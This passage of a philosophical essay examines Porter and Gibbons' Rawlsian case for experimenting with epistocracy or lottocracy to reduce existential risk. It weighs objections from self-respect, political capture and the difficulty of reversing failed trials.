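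The problem with that reply is that the difference principle applies to people's advantages as a whole, so a large enough rise in income could make up for losing a vote. Rawls' priority of liberty forbids that trade. Porter and Gibbons want to permit unequal votes for the sake of survival and the other liberties, but their conception seems to permit them for the sake of prosperity as well. Fair equality of opportunity does little to prevent this. As the philosopher David Estlund points out in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* (2023), that principle gives people a fair chance at whatever positions exist, but does not settle whether there should be different classes of voter. A voting exam would satisfy it if everyone had an equal chance to prepare.

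The simplest repair would be to allow unequal political liberty only when it better protects the lives and other liberties of the people who have less of it. But that is very close to the rule Rawls already had. Estlund argues that Rawls never treated one person, one vote as a fundamental requirement of justice. On this reading, equal votes are a strong presumption, which a society may set aside whenever unequal votes would better protect the other liberties of those with fewer votes, even if it faces no catastrophe. If Estlund is right, Porter and Gibbons are attacking a requirement that Rawls did not quite impose, and they differ from him over the burden of proof. Rawls would want someone to show that unequal votes protect the people with fewer votes, whereas Porter and Gibbons think it is enough that unequal votes might protect them.

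Estlund's reading fits the passage about Mill well, but it fits other passages less well. Estlund places unequal voting within Rawls' account of an ideally just society because unequal voting does not presuppose that anyone has acted unjustly. But Rawls includes unequal political liberty among his examples of nonideal theory, which covers adjustments to natural and historical limitations as well as responses to injustice. He adds that a society making such adjustments must be moving towards conditions in which it no longer needs them. Existential risk will probably never disappear, so an inequality justified by it might never end. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls also allowed permanent conditions of political life to justify restrictions on liberty. He did, but his main examples were restrictions that apply equally to everyone, such as limits on what a majority may decide.

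### Four objections on Rawls' behalf

One objection Porter and Gibbons consider is that Rawls' two principles apply only in favourable circumstances, when a society is rich enough to make the basic liberties effective. Every society faces existential risk, so perhaps circumstances are never favourable, and the risk has no bearing on what justice requires when they are. Porter and Gibbons answer that Rawls thought circumstances in the United States were favourable, although he knew that it had nuclear weapons and could be destroyed by them. Even if the objection succeeded, it would do little to support the case for requiring democracy. Rawls allowed societies to suspend some of the equal liberties in unfavourable circumstances, so there would be less reason to insist on equal votes if circumstances were never favourable.

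Another objection appeals to what Rawls called the strains of commitment. The parties' agreement is permanent, so they must not accept principles they could not live with if things turned out badly for them. A person who ended up with less political power than others might find the agreement intolerable. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls was worried about principles that fail to protect people's fundamental interests in developing their moral powers, and that their own principles protect those interests better.

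This reply assumes that the experiments go well. Rawls wanted the parties to be able to keep their agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case", and he excluded gambles with outcomes they could not accept. Still, he mainly had in mind people who lose their freedom for the sake of others' greater good. A citizen who lacks an equal vote but can speak, worship and work freely, and who shares in any gain in safety, is much better off than they are. So the strains of commitment count against risky experiments, but probably not against every epistocracy.

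The third objection is that Rawls' method is itself democratic, since the parties must agree unanimously. Porter and Gibbons answer that everyone must be able to accept the conception of justice, but that people could unanimously accept one that does not give them equal votes. Thomas Hobbes, for example, used a social contract to defend absolute monarchy. They could have gone further by noting that Rawls says the parties all reason alike, so their agreement can be treated as the choice of a single person picked at random. The objection fails, since unanimity among people who cannot disagree has little in common with an election.

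The last objection is more difficult because it offers another way to deal with existential risk. Perhaps the parties should still require democracy and leave the risk to the delegates who later write the constitution. Rawls imagined applying his theory in four stages. The parties first choose principles in the original position, then delegates write a constitution, legislators pass laws under it, and finally judges, officials and citizens apply the laws to particular cases. The veil of ignorance lifts gradually, so the delegates know their own society's resources, level of development and political culture. They may limit majority rule with devices such as a bill of rights or judicial review if these make the other liberties more secure.

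Porter and Gibbons reply that the delegates would have too little freedom, because they could choose only among democratic constitutions. Existing democracies have widely different constitutions, and they all do next to nothing about existential risk. Porter and Gibbons add that Rawls left the choice of constitutional devices to people who know the circumstances, and they see no reason to treat the distribution of votes differently. Judicial review already gives judges a power that other citizens lack, and nobody concludes from this that other citizens are morally inferior.

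Rawls thought limits on majority rule were easier to justify than unequal votes because he assumed that such limits fall equally on everyone. Judicial review, for example, takes some decisions away from all voters, whereas an epistocracy takes them away from only some.

How free the delegates would be depends again on how one reads Rawls. Rawls writes that a constitution without equal political rights would not be a just procedure, which supports Porter and Gibbons. But he also has the delegates judge proposals like Mill's from the point of view of those who would have fewer votes. If the delegates may approve such a proposal, they can already consider an epistocracy, and they know things about their own country that the parties don't. The parties would then have no need to remove equal political liberty from the first principle, because Rawls would already allow exceptions to it.

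## What are the strongest objections?

Porter and Gibbons omit Rawls' main argument for equal votes, the argument from self-respect. This argument is probably the best reason to resist their conclusion, because it appeals to the same two moral powers that they want to protect from catastrophe.

### Equal votes and self-respect

Rawls defines self-respect as a citizen's secure sense of having equal worth and a way of life worth pursuing. People who lack it lose the will to pursue anything, so they do not develop or exercise their moral powers. Rawls therefore thought the parties would want to avoid "at almost any cost" social conditions that undermine it. But he said little about why equal votes should matter so much to self-respect. Meena Krishnamurthy's *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value* (2013) tries to fill this gap with two arguments.

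One argument is that a country that denies the vote to a racial minority suggests that the minority's views about justice and the public good are worth less than other people's, since it could easily give everyone an equal vote. The other argument concerns the later effects of unequal political power. If rich people control legislation through campaign donations, the government may put most of the country's garbage dumps in a poor province and spend less on its schools and roads. The people there then have reason to conclude that their interests count for less.

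Krishnamurthy means this as a moral argument, not a prediction about feelings. Members of a low caste may feel equal to others in the eyes of God, but their society still treats their political judgement as inferior. So Porter and Gibbons could not answer the argument by showing that people who failed a voting exam felt content.

Porter and Gibbons reply briefly that unequal votes need not imply that anyone lacks the minimum level of the moral powers that equal citizenship requires. They say unequal votes need only imply that equal votes may not be the best way to deal with one very complex problem.

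This shows that a government could introduce an epistocracy without believing some citizens are morally inferior. But Krishnamurthy objects that the government withholds recognition from people who *have* reached the minimum. If it agrees that they are full citizens and still gives them no vote, they have more cause for complaint.

Krishnamurthy allows exceptions, however, and these help Porter and Gibbons more than their own reply does. People need not feel insulted that they aren't Supreme Court judges, because the job takes special knowledge and skill. Giving Wyoming as many senators as New York doesn't insult New Yorkers either, since the Senate stops large states from constantly outvoting small ones. An epistocrat can similarly argue that voting on pandemic policy takes skill.

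Krishnamurthy answers that knowledge does not make people impartial. Educated people with extra votes would tend to favour their own interests, and the poorest of the less educated would probably lose most. Anyone who proposes unequal votes therefore needs a "powerful (and not just a plausible) argument" that unequal votes would benefit the people who have fewer. Porter and Gibbons claim only that such a benefit is plausible.

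The worry about partiality is weaker for extinction than for taxation, since an asteroid would kill the educated too. Porter and Gibbons could therefore limit unequal power to decisions about catastrophic risks. For example, a panel of qualified citizens might have a veto over dangerous research, while ordinary elections decided everything else. People's interests would still diverge somewhat, such as over which town gets a high-security virus laboratory. But this scheme would threaten self-respect much less than an exam for all voters.

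Lottocracy also does fairly well. Krishnamurthy considers Estlund's imaginary "Queen for a day" system, in which a randomly chosen citizen decides one political issue. It treats everyone equally, since all have the same chance of being queen, but Krishnamurthy rejects it because the queen might lack the skill to protect basic liberties or might ban a minority's religion. Both dangers are smaller if hundreds of randomly chosen people study an issue together and the constitution protects the other liberties.

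Porter and Gibbons believe that existential risk would outweigh self-respect even if Rawls' argument succeeded. Whether it would depends on how much safer people would become. Someone facing a one in six chance of catastrophe might gladly give up a vote to halve that risk, but could reasonably refuse to give it up for a trial that was as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. They would lose their equal standing as soon as the trial began, even if it never made them safer. A fuller defence may follow, since Porter's curriculum vitae lists an unpublished draft called "Rawls' Argument from Self-respect".

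### Porter's other arguments against democracy

Porter also has two arguments that democracy is objectionable for reasons other than bad policies. Porter has outlined them in a research statement and a conference abstract, but does not seem to have published either argument in full.

According to the statement hosted by the University of Colorado Boulder, the irresponsible coercion argument is that democracy leads many citizens to use coercive power over others irresponsibly. Voters help decide which laws the police will enforce against their neighbours, and many take little care in doing so. Porter considers this objectionable whatever the consequences.

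The other argument concerns what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, respect for people simply as human beings. In *The Loss of Recognition Respect Argument Against Democracy*, Porter argues that citizens lose this respect for one another when they see others using political power irresponsibly, and that this leads to antagonism, dehumanization and even political violence. Some lotteries for office might do less damage, because fewer people would be able to misuse power.

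If Porter is right, Krishnamurthy's view that equal votes support respect is too simple. A constitution might express equal respect for all citizens while its elections led them to despise each other. This could happen, but it gives little support to epistocracy. A voter exam would produce an official list of people the state considered unfit to vote, which seems unlikely to make everyone else respect them more.

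The irresponsible coercion argument also favours lottocracy. Cutting an electorate from ten million to one million would still leave each voter with almost no influence, and so little incentive to study the issues beyond what the exam required. A member of a 450-seat legislature would have a much stronger reason to take care.

### Does the "always" standard prove too much?

Hardly any institution could pass the test Porter and Gibbons set for democracy, which is whether it *always* minimizes existential risk. To pass, an institution would have to be at least as safe in every affluent society as every alternative, including those nobody has invented.

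Porter's argument would also count against other parts of Rawls' theory. Freedom of association probably does not always minimize existential risk, since it protects apocalyptic sects until they break the law. The difference principle probably does not either, since a government might save more lives by spending some of the money meant for the worst off on preventing pandemics. Nobody knows, moreover, which system of liberties would be safest.

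Porter and Gibbons accept part of this, since they would let the parties reject other requirements that hinder prevention. But they let the parties reject democracy on weaker grounds, because they never claim to know that it hinders prevention. If doubt is enough to remove equal votes, it should also be enough to remove freedom of association. Little would then remain of the conditions they use to exclude dictatorships.

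Some philosophers already take the more general worry seriously. Michael Huemer (2020) thinks that political freedom has been almost entirely good so far, but discusses its dangers under the heading "Freedom + Technology = Existential Risk". He points out that freer societies have more crime. If one criminal could someday build a weapon capable of killing everyone, that danger might outweigh all the benefits of freedom.

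Porter and Gibbons could reply that some liberties are more than a means of protecting the moral powers. People who are not allowed to choose their own religion cannot fully exercise their capacity for a conception of the good, so a state that abolished freedom of conscience to protect that capacity would destroy part of what it was trying to protect. Rawls thought the role of political liberty, by contrast, might be largely instrumental. The reply gives a good reason to treat conscience differently from voting, but it is less convincing for the difference principle, or for the freedom to form associations that have nothing to do with anyone's deepest beliefs.

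Porter and Gibbons could also cite the peace and prosperity of existing democracies, much of which they suggest may be due to liberal institutions. That is a reason to keep those institutions, but it does not show that they *always* minimize existential risk. Porter and Gibbons would have to relax that standard for the liberties they want to keep, and a defender of democracy could ask them to relax it for democracy too.

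A fairer test would be whether an institution is likely to do better than the realistic alternatives in nearly all affluent societies. Democracy might still fail it, but its record against the other systems people have tried would count in its favour.

Political experimentalism does not pass the "always" test either. Permitting trials does not require any society to hold one, but it lets some societies adopt more dangerous systems, and their mistakes could kill people elsewhere. So it is doubtful that permitting trials always minimizes existential risk, and by the same argument the parties have some reason not to permit them.

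### Could the trials make things worse?

Porter and Gibbons count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so a trial of epistocracy that went badly enough could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. The most familiar way this could happen is through political capture. An epistocracy needs a way to identify knowledgeable citizens, usually an exam, and whoever writes the exam can rig it. The legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks governments would be tempted to favour their own supporters. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem considers it highly certain that they would use the exam to keep ethnic minorities and other vulnerable people from voting.

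In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons (2025) replies that capture would be harder than these critics think. Opponents could challenge a biased exam in court, as Americans have sometimes successfully challenged electoral districts drawn along racial lines. They could also work out the likely questions and teach their supporters the answers, or even pay them to learn.

Gibbons admits that neither remedy is reliable. The US Supreme Court has declined to decide cases about districts drawn for party advantage, and it might treat voting exams the same way. It is also easier to write an exam that one's own supporters can already pass than to teach millions of other people to pass it.

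Gibbons adds that many widely accepted institutions have the same weakness. Governments can use laws against misinformation to silence opponents, immigration rules to admit likely supporters, and taxes to drive hostile voters away. Gibbons is unsure whether capture is more likely or more harmful under epistocracy, but still considers it a serious problem. Gibbons went further in an earlier article, *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (2022), suggesting that the risk of abuse might outweigh any benefits of epistocracy.

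The comparison with other institutions does not account for how hard it would be to undo the damage from a rigged voting exam. If a party abuses its power to tax, most of the people it taxed can still vote against it at the next election, but opponents excluded by a rigged exam cannot.

Gibbons also says that opponents could challenge voting exams more easily than some other abuses, because many constitutions protect political equality. But a country would have to weaken that protection before it could introduce an epistocracy. Rules against racial discrimination might remain, but they would not help people whom the exam excluded because of the party they support.

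In *The Power of the Multitude*, Samuel Bagg (2018) defends democracy as a safeguard against this kind of danger. Bagg argues that competitive elections and universal suffrage are valuable because they disable some of the means elites use to entrench themselves, and does not claim that average voters are reliable. This argument is harder for Porter and Gibbons to answer than the claim that crowds are wise, because it could be sound even if they are right about voters' ignorance. It has less force against lottocracy, which Guerrero recommends partly because elected officials so often serve powerful interests.

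Porter and Gibbons's principles forbid a rigged exam, since it would not benefit the people it excluded, but governments do not always obey principles of justice. In a well-ordered society they nearly always would, but politicians there would also be less inclined to leave burdens to later generations. Porter and Gibbons cannot assume that examiners would be just while politicians remained short-termist.

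An invented example shows how important it is to be able to end a trial. Suppose existential risk over the next century is 10% under democracy, and an untried system is equally likely to lower it to 6% or raise it to 14%. Suppose also that the trial itself is too short to add any risk.

- If people can tell how well the new system works and can go back, they will either keep it, with a risk of 6%, or return to democracy, with a risk of 10%. The expected risk is 8%.
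- If they can go back but judge the result correctly only three times out of four, the expected risk is 9%.
- If they cannot go back, the expected risk is the average of 6% and 14%. That is 10%, the same as if they had never held the trial.

All of the trial's expected benefit comes from the chance to learn and stop, and a small risk of permanent tyranny could cancel that benefit. Even if people always judged the result correctly, the trial would do more harm than good if the chance of permanent tyranny exceeded about 2.2%. If they judged correctly only three times out of four, the limit would be about 1.1%.

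The result would be hard to judge because survival is weak evidence of safety. Even a century of survival under the new system would raise the probability that the society had the safer version only from 50% to about 52%. A government that wanted to keep its power could also make indirect signs of safety, such as vaccine stockpiles, look good.

Short trials might also be misleading. In *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, Simon Goldstein criticizes Brennan's proposal for an epistocratic veto by considering how people would behave once they had adjusted to it. A brief trial could miss these equilibrium effects, because politicians may behave differently when they expect the old system to return.

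Going back may also be hard. Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that institutions tend to reproduce themselves and constrain later choices, as the US Constitution still does. They also mention Caplan's worry that AI surveillance and life extension might let dictators keep power for a very long time.

People would probably learn the least about existential risk from the safest trials. A town could try lottocracy without much danger, because the national government could stop it, but towns do not control nuclear weapons or regulate virus research. A national trial would be more informative and harder to end. As a safeguard, a law could restore equal voting automatically after ten years unless all citizens, voting as equals, renewed the trial. Citizens would then keep the final say over the constitution, which is much of what the requirement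 of democracy protects.

### Reception and related positions

Porter and Gibbons' article has attracted little published discussion. Lingnan University's page for it shows two Scopus citations, and nobody seems to have published a reply. Krishnamurthy wrote about Rawls more than a decade before the article appeared, and Somin, Klocksiem, Bagg and Goldstein criticize epistocracy in general. Nobody seems to have argued in print that the "always" standard threatens other liberties, although Porter and Gibbons partly anticipate this objection.

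Schmidt and Barrett's project is the closest to Porter and Gibbons's. They explore "institutional longtermism", the view that people evaluating institutions should often give significant weight to expected effects in the very distant future. They argue mainly from beneficence, the duty to do good, whereas Porter and Gibbons argue from justice. Schmidt and Barrett conclude that values such as equality and democracy conflict less clearly with longtermism than they first seem to, and that some political values may even support it. They also recommend experimenting with institutions so that societies get better at improving them. A society could follow this advice and still keep equal votes, by trying out different legislatures, voting rules or bodies that represent future generations.

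One advantage of Porter and Gibbons's argument is that the parties in the original position have reason to want protection from a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, even if they give no weight to people millions of years from now. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that the case for giving weight to those people depends on disputed assumptions. One is that a future with more happy lives is better. Another is that the risk of extinction will become very low after the next century or so, since otherwise humanity would probably die out before long anyway.

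Cremer and Kemp are more doubtful about the expertise an epistocracy would depend on. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that existing methods of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. Scholars in the field struggle to define their terms precisely, deal with uncertainty and accommodate people's different values. If they are right, it would be hard to write an exam that identified the citizens best able to prevent a catastrophe, because the examiners would have to treat disputed judgements as correct answers.

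Cremer and Kemp also want scholars to separate ethical questions about extinction and different forms of society from the analysis of how extinction and global catastrophe might happen. Porter and Gibbons instead build a moral judgement into their definition, which groups extinction with permanent oppression. This makes it easy to overlook that reducing one danger can increase the other. For example, a government with sweeping surveillance powers might be better at stopping engineered pandemics but also more likely to become a lasting tyranny.
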